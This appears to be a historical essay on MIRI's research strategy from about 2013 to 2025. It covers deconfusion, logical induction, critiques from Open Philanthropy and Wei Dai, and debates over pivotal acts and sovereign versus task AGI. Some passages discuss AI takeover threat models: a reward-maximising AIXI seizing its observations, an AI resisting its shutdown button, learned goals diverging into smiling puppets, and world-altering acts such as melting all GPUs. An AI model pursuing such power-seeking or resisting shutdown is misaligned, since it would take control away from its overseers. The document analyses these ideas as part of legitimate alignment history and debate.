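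Soares put the chance that the framework would prove inadequate at about 15%. He agreed that Shannon had needed to know the rules of chess, but he thought the AI textbooks of 2014 were more like manuals for the programming languages of 1950. He added that MIRI had only three researchers and that he would not discourage anyone from trying another route. I think the objection still stands, because a theory of the ideal case helps only if it idealises the right thing, and the hobbyist and Soares disagreed about where evidence of whether it did would come from.

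In June 2015, days after he became director, Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible. One question was how MIRI could make its work relevant to future developers when it had no AGI to experiment on. Soares imagined someone asking Andrei Kolmogorov the same thing while he was working out the axioms of probability. Kolmogorov could hardly have estimated his probability of success before he had settled what probability meant. The analogy makes MIRI's position look stronger than it was, because mathematicians, gamblers and insurers had been calculating probabilities for more than two centuries by then, and Kolmogorov knew what his axioms had to account for.

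Soares hoped that the next five years would produce a "fully naturalized AIXI", a theoretical understanding of how to produce a Friendly AI by brute force. AIXI itself was unsuitable because it is modelled as separate from its environment. It also maximises a reward defined on what it observes, so a powerful version would try to seize control of its observations. Soares's test case was a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is simple and involves no ethics, yet he could not have written the program even with unlimited computing power.

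Wei Dai asked in the same discussion how Soares knew that MIRI's work would not be irrelevant or help others build an unfriendly AI. Soares admitted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring AGI closer. He would still rather have AGI in ten years, built on solid foundations, than in twenty years, made of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". That preference makes sense only if developers use the theory in their systems, so in 2015 Soares expected them to build on MIRI's results as well as to think more clearly because of them.

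### What the guides asked people to study

MIRI changed its advice to newcomers several times. Readers can follow the changes through the dated notes in the later copy of Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*.

| Date | What a newcomer should study or do | To what end |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2014 | Louie Helm's list of courses, including algorithms, functional programming, quantum computing and machine learning | To learn anything that might bear on Friendly AI |
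| November 2014 | Logic, computability, probability and type theory; at first no AI textbook | To understand MIRI's current open problems |
| September 2016 | The same, with a pointer to a second agenda on machine learning | To contribute to either agenda |
| March 2019 | Programmers: apply for workshops and engineering jobs. Others: read "Embedded Agency", MIRI's newer introduction to agent foundations | To join the new research directions, or to learn about the older problems |
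| June 2022 | General guides to alignment research, mostly on other sites | To contribute to alignment, at MIRI or elsewhere |

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* returned to the list soon after readers complained. The guide later recommended statistics too, for people who wanted to work on the second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016).

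Until 2016 the guide took students from textbooks to an open problem, which they were supposed to solve before posting the solution on a forum. But in 2019 MIRI told programmers that they didn't need to be familiar with its research at all. The body of the guide hardly changed after 2015, so its statements of purpose date from that year. One of them is that people will be safer if they have a theory of general intelligence before they try to build a practical superintelligence.

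### Open Philanthropy's doubts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded MIRI in 2016 but expressed strong reservations about its research. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers had reviewed five MIRI papers, and some of them found some of the work novel and impressive. Open Philanthropy still tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other technical work.

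In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it, and had fallen back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
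3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers therefore need the description before they build the system.

Dewey thought the aim was a complete and principled account of an ideal reasoner, perhaps an improved AIXI, that set efficiency aside. This matches what Soares had hoped for in 2015. Dewey also compared the work to basic science, in which researchers follow a sense of being fundamentally confused. His examples included Faraday and Maxwell.

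He doubted that the theory would work, and put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI systems at roughly 25%. He also counted it against the theory that so few AI researchers had taken it up. He estimated that, if people did little other alignment research, a mature version would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned systems. But he was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the right figure for funding decisions.

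Dewey's best argument was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. AIXI was the nearest thing to such a description, and he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it inspiring. Someone might show that a neural network approximates an ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how the network fails. He nevertheless favoured supporting some of this work, because hardly anyone else would do it and a 10% chance that it would help was worth having.

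Soares, then MIRI's director, replied in 2017 that the four steps were a decent summary, but he softened the third. He said that small mistakes early in a design can make a system extremely hard to align, much as a minor decision about the C programming language in the early 1970s still causes security holes. He did not expect AGI code to be free of bugs or proven safe, and he thought a seriously flawed design would most likely produce a system that did not work. Fallenstein had argued in 2013 that a self-modifying AI needs a degree of confidence that only formal proof can give. MIRI's position may have changed since then, or the two may have disagreed all along.

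He also said that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will be uncertain about logical facts, and its developers ought to understand how it handles them. MIRI had no particular disaster in mind. He hoped a good theory would be useful in the way Bayesian probability is useful in machine learning. When Dewey asked how the research related to specific failures, MIRI answered that each piece of theory should help somewhat with many failures at once. That may be true of basic science in general, but it gives a funder little to check, since no failure would count against any particular result.

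### Deconfusion

The term "deconfusion" dates from November 2018, when Soares defined it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer puzzled, although he was not as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. One person can do the work of deconfusion and pass the result on to everybody else.

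He thought the same had happened to the subject of AI risk. In 1998 even serious people said that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what was right, or that someone could just unplug it. Twenty years later a teenager could skip these arguments by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Soares explained MIRI's aim by comparing it to the work of Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. Maxwell read the notes and condensed them into a few equations that other people could use. Soares wrote that MIRI's work at the time was at best like Faraday's notes. He hoped that it would eventually yield something more like Maxwell's equations, though he did not expect a theory of alignment to be nearly so compact. One weakness of the comparison,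 which he did not discuss, is that MIRI's theorists had no AGI on which to test their ideas, whereas Faraday could find his mistakes by experimenting on real magnets and wires.

Soares then argued that people could build AGI without clear concepts but would need them to aim it safely. Evolution produced human intelligence blindly, and although it selected for the spread of genes, humans want ice cream and use birth control. Developers who train a system by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to improve its score, might likewise end up with a system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for. To prevent this, they would need precise ideas of "optimisation" and "aiming", and Soares admitted that he had to take care to avoid talking nonsense when explaining either.

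For example, the Go program AlphaGo seems safe partly because it reasons about a board and not about the world, but he could not yet say what it means to reason about the world. It cannot require an accurate model of reality, because hunter-gatherers did it while believing in forest spirits and knowing no physics. He suspected that the question itself was confused, and that nobody could state part of the alignment problem precisely until someone found a better question.

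Yudkowsky had made the same point in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world where people want to land on the Moon but have neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. A researcher there studies how fast one would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle the Earth forever. People who cannot answer such a question do not understand the journey to the Moon well enough to plan it, even though nobody intends to fire the cannonball and the answer will not give anyone a rocket. Soares likewise wrote that the point of agent foundations was to remove confusions so that future developers could see the problem clearly, not that its solutions "directly tell us how to build well-aligned AGI systems".

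The theorists in the dialogue do not know that orbital mechanics will turn out to be the right theory, and MIRI did not know whether its own theory would. Readers do know about orbital mechanics, so the analogy makes the order of work look obvious. A commenter on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, suggested that MIRI was creating some of its own confusion. Machine learning researchers use "optimisation" for finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and the commenter doubted that the two had much in common. If so, choosing words more carefully might remove part of the difficulty without new mathematics.

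### Logical induction

Soares's main example of deconfusion was logical induction, a theory of logical uncertainty. His guide illustrates the problem with a ball that rolls through a complicated machine in a closed box and leaves by one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about where the ball will come out, while someone who knows the machine exactly but has no time to trace the ball's path has logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory describes only the first kind, since it assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from their knowledge.

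In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a solution modelled on a betting market. For each mathematical statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The price of the share on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day, and a slow theorem-prover keeps settling more statements. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. The definition is then short:

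*A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.*

Suppose the market keeps pricing a series of statements that very remote digits of π are sevens at 20 cents each. If one in ten is true, a trader that sells a share in each collects 20 cents and pays out 10 cents per share on average, so its profits grow forever. A logical inductor must therefore bring the price to about 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the definition. It simulates the traders and each day sets prices at which they can gain almost nothing, but it is much too slow for practical use.

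Soares said he was excited that MIRI could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, rather than by the algorithm or the theorems themselves. A few years earlier, nobody there could write down any such theory, even one that worked only in principle. He thought logical induction gave at least a clue to why mathematicians say "probably" about unproved statements and to how a real AI might reason about mathematics, though he did not claim that it settled the matter. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and Soares wrote that it was not meant for them to use.

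This is a good example for him, because the question had no precise answer before 2016 and afterwards had one that other people could examine. It is an equally good example of the idealised solutions that MIRI wanted for the problems listed in its 2014 agenda. But the use he expected people to make of such a theory had changed. In 2015 he thought that a theory of logical uncertainty would probably hasten AGI and strengthen the systems built on it. In 2018 he valued the theory as a sign that its authors understood more than before.

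### An old reason under a new name

The idea behind deconfusion appeared well before 2018, when the word was new to MIRI's strategy posts, so nobody invented it that year to explain disappointing results. Soares used the idea in November 2014, when he called friendliness an amorphous blob, and again in 2015, when he compared MIRI to Kolmogorov. Dewey's 2017 account, which he based on many conversations with MIRI, included the confusion, the basic science and the pair of physicists.

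Deconfusion had not always been the leading reason. In April 2013 MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems, which amounted to deconfusion although MIRI did not yet call it that, but it started with the problems it could already state. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein likewise asked for concrete problems that allowed immediate progress. By 2018 deconfusion had gone from a long-term hope to the main purpose of the work.

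By contrast, MIRI came to promise less help with design. Soares's statement that solutions would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AGI is consistent with the agenda, which never offered a blueprint. But making systems "drastically easier" to design, fully naturalising AIXI within five years, and building systems on solid foundations are larger promises than providing an unobstructed view of the problem. They are also easier to check, since an outsider can see whether someone has written down the ideal diamond-maker. Soares conceded in 2018 that people had to judge deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without the concept of deconfusion most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". The case for MIRI's work therefore depended heavily on deconfusion, which MIRI's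 own researchers were best placed to judge.

Accounts since 2022 have done little to settle what the theory was for. In June 2022 MIRI added a note to the research guide that directs newcomers elsewhere but doesn't explain the purpose of the older programme. MIRI based its change of priorities in January 2024 on a judgement about the pace of alignment research. Only Dai's 2025 account differs from Soares's. It describes a plan to create a world-altering Friendly AI, which would make the theory preparation for a particular machine. The early texts partly support Dai. Soares wrote in 2014 that the search for Friendly AI designs could start once MIRI had its formal description, but he said in June 2015 that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI "right now".

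## Who was supposed to build the AI

Soares said in 2015 that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI "right now", which left open whether it meant to build one later. People who knew MIRI well still disagree about this. In late 2025 Dai made two separate claims in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, that MIRI's plan around 2013 had been to build a world-altering Friendly AI and that the plan was bad.

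### Habryka, Taylor and Dai

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Dai's account of MIRI's history. As he remembered it, MIRI was trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a large public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the high-stakes decisions about AGI. Habryka had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers, so his first-hand knowledge begins around 2015. He said he understood MIRI much less well during the four or five years when it kept its research confidential.

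Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, remembered colleagues discussing pivotal acts, meaning single actions large enough to end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI. One example was melting all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, she was told that the act had to be much bigger "to fix the game board". Her colleagues believed that only an aligned AGI could carry out such an act. But she did not know how much influence MIRI thought it had, and she did not claim that MIRI intended to carry out the act itself.

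Dai has followed MIRI for longer than either of them, but from a distance. He was not part of any of the in-person communities around LessWrong, and Yudkowsky left many of his posts unanswered, so he called his old debate with Yudkowsky an "attempted or proxy debate". He knows the written arguments very well but has little first-hand knowledge of what MIRI's staff told one another.

Much of the disagreement comes from the three of them describing different years. Dai was writing about 2013 and earlier, before the period Habryka saw for himself. After rereading some of the old discussions, Habryka was "more sold" that people had seriously debated whether to build a Friendly AI. He still rejected Dai's original wording, in which the AI was to take over the world. He saw an enormous difference between planning a takeover and advising, as he does himself, that whoever builds a very powerful AI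 anyway should use it to end the danger. Preferably, the builder would have a claim to legitimacy. Dai then removed the takeover from his post but kept the claim that MIRI planned to build the AI.

### "'Someone' is us"

The evidence for Dai's claim is clearest before 2013. In the video from the thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, which dates from 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky says the Singularity Institute's mission is to build a Friendly AI. He mentions other aims, such as encouraging more people to work on the problem, but sums up the main reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He describes his own job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one.

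By 2013 Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to create a Friendly AI itself. He said so in a footnote to *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, a MIRI post from June 2013, explaining that he was writing about the value of humanity in general creating a Friendly AI, whereas Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating it. When the two updated the bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on the mission statement. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise researchers and leaders, and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

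The compromise is in the words "as necessary", which Muehlhauser emphasised when he quoted the passage. With this wording, MIRI may build an AI but isn't committed to doing so, and the words don't specify who decides when it has become necessary. Yudkowsky, who expected nobody else to build the AI, could read them as a description of the plan. Muehlhauser hoped the need would never arise, though he accepted that building one might be the wisest course as the first AGI drew nearer. He also noted that few people thought a nonprofit research group had much chance of building AGI first. He worried that the world's elites might ignore the problem until AGI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to develop the mathematics in time.

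He was blunter on LessWrong that year, where he doubted that "the most likely winning scenario involves MIRI building most of an FAI itself", counting MIRI's descendants as part of MIRI. He agreed with a commenter that his strategy did not depend on whether MIRI ever built an AI. He saw some chance that MIRI would have to try if no bigger and richer organisation did. If AGI came surprisingly soon, which for him meant in about twenty years, he thought MIRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and their friends might be the only hope. Otherwise he wanted as much research as possible to be ready by the time AGI was close, for whoever needed it.

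Yet someone writing on MIRI's behalf, most likely Yudkowsky, took the opposite view in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2013 or 2014. The writer defined success as "actually constructing an FAI" and thought it would be very dangerous for MIRI to organise itself in any way that did not aim at this.

MIRI put neither position into its strategy documents. In April 2013 and again in June 2014, it did not say who would build the AI, so readers had to infer it. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), one reader saw MIRI's mathematical work and its outreach to academics as an alternative to having a small team build the AI. Dai saw them as preparation for such a team, because they would give MIRI more people to hire from and let academics work on the problems that Yudkowsky considered safe to share. The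 reader agreed that this was the intention, but pointed out that the same work would let MIRI choose either course later. This may be why the plans left the question open, since two leaders who disagreed about the final step could still agree on what to do for the next few years.

### The conversation of October 2013

Yudkowsky explained his position most fully in a conversation that he and Muehlhauser had with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, which MIRI dated to 27 October 2013 and announced in January 2014. Early on, Karnofsky listed three key questions, including whether MIRI should mainly be thinking about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or about producing results for anyone to use. When he listed his three big questions again much later in the day, he did not include this one. In between, the group spent much of the time discussing whether designers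 have to build Friendliness into an AI from the ground up. Yudkowsky's view that they do was his main reason for caring who the designers were.

According to a transcript on Open Philanthropy's site, Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world and showing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought parts of an existing system might be reusable in a Friendly AI, but doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to an overall architecture designed without it. The builders would therefore need to have worked with far more concern for safety than he saw in any AI project at the time. He added that the work did not necessarily have to happen in "MIRI's basement".

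That remark matters for the 2025 dispute, in which a participant used Perplexity to generate a history of MIRI's strategy. According to the history's closing summary, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of influencing other projects in favour of a community that will "just" do the job itself. The summary combines two separate statements, since "just go do it" was his answer when Karnofsky asked what MIRI was working on and why. It also omits what he said about the basement. He ruled out rescuing a careless project at the last minute, but he did not rule out a careful project run by somebody else.

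Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and people he had trained. He wanted a large, decentralised academic field with the standing of string theory, and he expected cooperation once people recognised the danger, because governments had taken control of dangerous technologies before. Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could picture how the world might go, within five years, from nobody knowing how to build an AGI to everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI. He thought that getting the values right was about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing all of this would therefore reveal much of what it takes to build an AGI, and Muehlhauser expected that somebody would use it for that.

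Muehlhauser asked how a team at a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI, which he called a very common and quite reasonable objection. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. This explains why he was working on the problem, but not why anyone should expect his team to finish first.

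His plan depended on MIRI being the only group working on the problem, though he was never confident that it was. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a Friendly AI project much further along than MIRI's, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody else was working on it. The MIRI representative in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* also argued from the premise that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work.

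Dai's phrase "MIRI's plan" therefore describes Yudkowsky's intention reasonably well, though he would have accepted a suitable substitute for MIRI. It doesn't describe the intention of Muehlhauser, who was in charge.

### From a sovereign to a task AGI

The people who gave accounts in 2025 were also talking about different kinds of AI. The Friendly AI of the early plan was what people later called a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good for humanity without waiting for orders. Yudkowsky proposed that it aim at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A task AGI, by contrast, is a powerful AI that carries out limited tasks its operators give it.

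In October 2013 Yudkowsky was dismissive of powerful AIs that were not sovereigns. Karnofsky had proposed an AI that would work like Google Maps, which computes and displays a route but leaves the driving to people. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky says that wanting such a planner but not a sovereign is like wanting something "both blue and not blue". He thought an AI that had no goals and only answered questions might be possible, but that it would take fifty years more work than a Friendly AI.

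He had nevertheless moved partway towards favouring a more limited AI. He said CEV was "already off to the side" because it was too difficult for the time being. He thought it very plausible that designers would one day believe they basically knew what CEV looked like, but feel very unsure of getting it right at the first attempt. They would then weaken the design and keep people in the loop. He thought they should use the resulting AI to get out of that situation, not to "immediately go off and optimize the galaxy". Later in the conversation he offered Steinhardt the open problem of designing an agent that pursues a goal but doesn't stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. A solution would be most useful to people who intend to stay in control of their AI.

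Yudkowsky developed the idea on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and alignment. Commenters on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quoted two Arbital pages. The page on pivotal acts gives examples of what a limited task AGI might do. It could copy people's minds into computers and run them at speeds closer to an AI's. It could stop anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a time. Or it could develop nanotechnology that would let its operators do one of these things.

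The Perplexity history dates the page on task-directed AGI to 9 June 2015 and calls this the "smoking gun" for a change of strategy. The copy it cites also shows an update in March 2017, so the wording people quote today may have been written later. Even if the date is right, it shows only that Yudkowsky had written about the idea by then, not that MIRI had adopted it. The history also suggests that the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014 supplied the vocabulary and probably prompted the change. But Yudkowsky was already using the word "sovereign" nine months earlier, when Muehlhauser had a draft of the book.

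People remember the change as happening slightly later. The participant who tentatively dated it to around 2016 (Eli Tyre, according to the Perplexity history) called it an intentional switch. He believed that MIRI first aimed to design a sovereign that would carry out CEV, and later a minimal AI for science and engineering that would stabilise the world so that a team, probably of uploaded people, could solve the full problem of Friendliness. Another commenter, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, remembered thinking mostly about a minimal AGI that could shut down AI research, with the sovereign as a useful test case for thought experiments. These recollections are compatible with a gradual change that began in 2013 or soon after, but they don't support a single date.

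The new target made it matter more who built the AI. Yudkowsky acknowledges on Arbital that a task AGI may tempt its users in ways that a sovereign would not, because its operators can misuse it for as long as they use it, while a sovereign's makers can misuse it mainly during development. Taylor read this as an admission that the plan would concentrate enormous power. People at MIRI also expected AGI to be so far ahead of everything else that even a deliberately limited and inefficient one could outdo all competitors, which would concentrate power further.

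### The plan of December 2017

MIRI (2017) published its most complete account of how things might go well in that year's fundraiser post. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked for the likeliest way to get there, and repeated the question until it arrived at something people could do at once:

1. In the long run, humanity works out what the best possible future is and brings it about. Nobody can yet say much about that future with confidence, and anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
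2. People therefore need a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement, and perhaps to solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. This requires a technology that can remove the danger.
5. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other means of producing such a technology in time. The likeliest route was therefore a task-based AGI that automates a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
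6. Developers should build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities those tasks require, because every further capability makes alignment harder.
7. The developers need to belong to a "strategically adequate" project that is well ahead of its rivals, and they need to understand how each part of their system solves its share of the problem.
8. To make such understanding possible, leading researchers have to steer early towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

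MIRI considered a project adequate if it had strong security, closed research, trustworthy leadership, sufficient resources, a commitment to the common good and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It did not believe any such project existed yet. Bensinger added a note to the post clarifying that "minimal" referred to what the AGI could do, not to how well its makers aligned it.

MIRI placed its research at the eighth step. It wanted to become less confused about which approaches to AGI would be easier to align, and to share what it learned with leading and up-and-coming developers. It thought anyone from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might build the first AGI, and it neither proposed itself nor ruled itself out. The same post announced new software-based research, which MIRI soon made confidential, so outsiders cannot be sure the public description was complete.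 Habryka thought the confidential research might have been an attempt "to maybe just build an aligned AI system".

In both 2013 and 2017, MIRI's leaders thought that almost nobody could make an AGI safe after building it in the ordinary way. In 2013 Yudkowsky took this as a reason to gather people who would do the work themselves. By 2017 MIRI also took it as a reason to reach other developers early, which was closer to what Muehlhauser had wanted all along.

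MIRI reasoned backwards from success, so the eight steps describe how a good outcome would most plausibly come about, without predicting that one would. MIRI also said that it was leaving out many subtleties and that less likely paths deserved some effort too. The largest gap is at the fourth step, where MIRI did not name the technology or say what anyone would do with it. Dai pointed out in 2025 that burning all the GPUs would not be enough, since people would start making new ones the next day. He added that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind and had kept it secret.

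The post closely matches Taylor's recollection. It also partly matches Habryka's, since MIRI presented itself as helping others to build safely. But Habryka also said that he had picked up the same strategy from Yudkowsky's Sequences, and that it must therefore be quite old. That is hard to reconcile with the video in which Yudkowsky says that the Institute exists to build the AI. Nobody in the thread produced a text in which MIRI said it planned to take over the world. However, preventing every hostile superintelligence would require power over every laboratory and government on Earth, at least for that purpose, and whether that counts as a takeover is largely a dispute about words.

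### Dai's case against the plan

The strength of Dai's objections to the plan does not depend on whether MIRI ever held it. Defenders could say the plan was worth trying because nobody in 2013 knew how hard alignment would be, and it might have proved easy. Dai replied in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy.

He thought MIRI was relying on home-made philosophy, in particular on Yudkowsky's metaethics, his account of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The builders would have put this account into a machine while it was still highly controversial among philosophers. There might also have been safety problems that a small team could not recognise. He argued that such a team could never be justifiably confident enough to launch its AI, so a cautious team would never launch it, which made the plan pointless, and launching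 it anyway would be reckless.

The argument goes back to 2013. Shulman had defended a small team, arguing that it could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Dai answered in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that philosophers had taken many steps in the right direction but had fully solved almost none of their significant problems. If the team could foresee that it would never meet its own standard, he saw no point in aiming for that outcome.

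He also objected that success would at some point have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most people, had they known, would not have trusted MIRI with it. He compared this with the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

His last objection was that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join a race. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. This is the weakest of the five objections. One commenter replied that MIRI could have tried to build an AI without Yudkowsky giving talks or introducing people to one another. The commenter also doubted that DeepMind's founders ever feared MIRI would build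 an AI first, since the two groups worked in very different technical directions.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied more generally that he had always understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, listing its faults does not refute it, and Dai had to compare it with the alternatives. A longer comment, which its writer described as about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate, made part of that comparison. Its writer argued that someone would eventually build a superintelligence, and that an official international project might follow better procedures but would also improvise its ethics, overlook hidden problems and put a few people within reach of enormous power.

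Byrnes was right about the form of the argument, but Dai did have an alternative. For years he had favoured using cloning or embryo selection to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. The objection in the longer comment was that brilliant people advance AI as well as safety, and that those already alive had probably done more for unfriendly AI than for Friendly AI. In a paper that participants dated to 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might "switch jobs" if a better technique appeared.

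Another commenter defended the plan on stricter terms, saying he would want a team to go ahead if it really had a solution, had checked it many times over and had found a sane way to settle questions of governance. Dai asked whether anyone had ever written down such a way. He also doubted that a small team working fast and in secret could check its own work, because cryptographers had published security proofs and found years later that a hidden assumption was false. The commenter thought this argument went too far, since experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure. Dai's standard was scrutiny by thousands of first-rate researchers over years or decades, which a secret project racing against others could not have had.

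Dai's argument that the plan was either pointless or reckless overlooks that a team that stops may already have learned something others can use, which is what Muehlhauser wanted from the research. Dai's answer in 2013 was that publishing such work would bring AGI closer and leave less time for anything else. His case is therefore stronger against Yudkowsky's version of the plan than against Muehlhauser's, where it depends on how much MIRI's theorems would have helped the builders of ordinary AI.

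The commenter's last defence was that nobody should build an AGI, but that if someone is going to anyway, it might be right for a group that has a way to align it to build it first. Dai said he would have been more inclined to excuse MIRI if it had said this at the time, but he could not recall it doing so. Even then, he would not have endorsed the principle, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless.

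## What MIRI said about machine learning

In its 2017 plan, MIRI counted on developers to choose kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. By then, the leading developers were working mostly with machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. MIRI had not discussed machine learning in its strategy posts of April 2013 and June 2014. It started a research programme on the subject in 2016, cut it back a year later, and then began writing its own software.

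Critics have since accused MIRI of wrongly betting against deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its defenders concede that Yudkowsky expected some approach other than neural networks to reach milestones such as strong play at Go, but they say MIRI looked for alternatives because it did not believe anyone could align deep learning systems. MIRI may also have begun with theory because there was little relevant machine learning to study in 2013, or because its staff preferred mathematics. All four explanations could be true, but they reflect differently on MIRI's judgement. Misjudging where AGI would come from was a mistake, while starting with theory for lack of anything else to study was not.

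### Four explanations and the early record

MIRI knew of relevant machine learning work when it wrote its technical agenda. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write out human intentions in full for a machine, so the machine would have to learn them. They compared this to recognising cats in pictures, where people can't write down a working rule but can build a system that learns one. They called inverse reinforcement learning a good start. In this method, which other researchers had described in 2000, a program infers what people want from what they do. They also described a typical way for such learning to go wrong. Suppose that designers label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the machine might then build smiling puppets.

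The first explanation is too strong a claim about 2014, and no text from 2013 supports it, so it is a reason added later. It is partly right, though. When MIRI took up machine learning, it cited recent progress in deep learning as its reason, so it evidently thought the subject had become more relevant since 2013.

The second explanation, that MIRI expected AGI to come from another kind of system, conflicts with what MIRI wrote in 2015 and 2016. In a fundraiser post from the summer of 2015, Soares said that MIRI concentrated on AI that people write as new software, as opposed to copies of human brains, but did not distinguish further between types of software. He wanted problems whose solutions would help designers make AI systems safer "regardless of their architecture". In May 2016 MIRI again described its general agenda as agnostic about whether AGI would resemble the machine learning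 of the day. For 2013, there is no text that supports or contradicts the explanation.

Yudkowsky may still have believed the forecast himself. Until 2016, MIRI's agnosticism also had the same practical effect as a forecast, since nobody there led a programme that assumed AGI would come from machine learning. An organisation that doesn't know what AGI will look like can search for problems that every design shares or divide its staff among several guesses, and for about three years MIRI did only the first.

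The third explanation is that work on current systems would not carry over to AGI. MIRI gave this reason as early as 2014, but its argument for it changed. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the practical work of aligning them. They accepted that research begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but considered making no preparations a larger risk. In 2018 Soares argued instead that even if researchers made great progress on the robustness of current systems, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align in practice. Unlike the 2014 argument, which depends on nobody knowing what AGI will look like, this one applies even if everybody knows that it will look like a larger version of what already exists. The reason grew stronger over those years and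 also became a criticism of deep learning.

Soares gave evidence for the fourth explanation. He wrote in 2018 that, besides wanting to improve humanity's chances of survival, most people at MIRI probably shared a "taste" for figuring out how the universe works at the most basic level, and that many had it before they joined. He meant this as a reason MIRI was a good place for such research, not as the reason it chose the research. The strategy could also have produced the preference, because MIRI selected researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science. The fourth explanation of the 2013 choice was given later, but it's believable.

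### Problems that MIRI considered solved in principle

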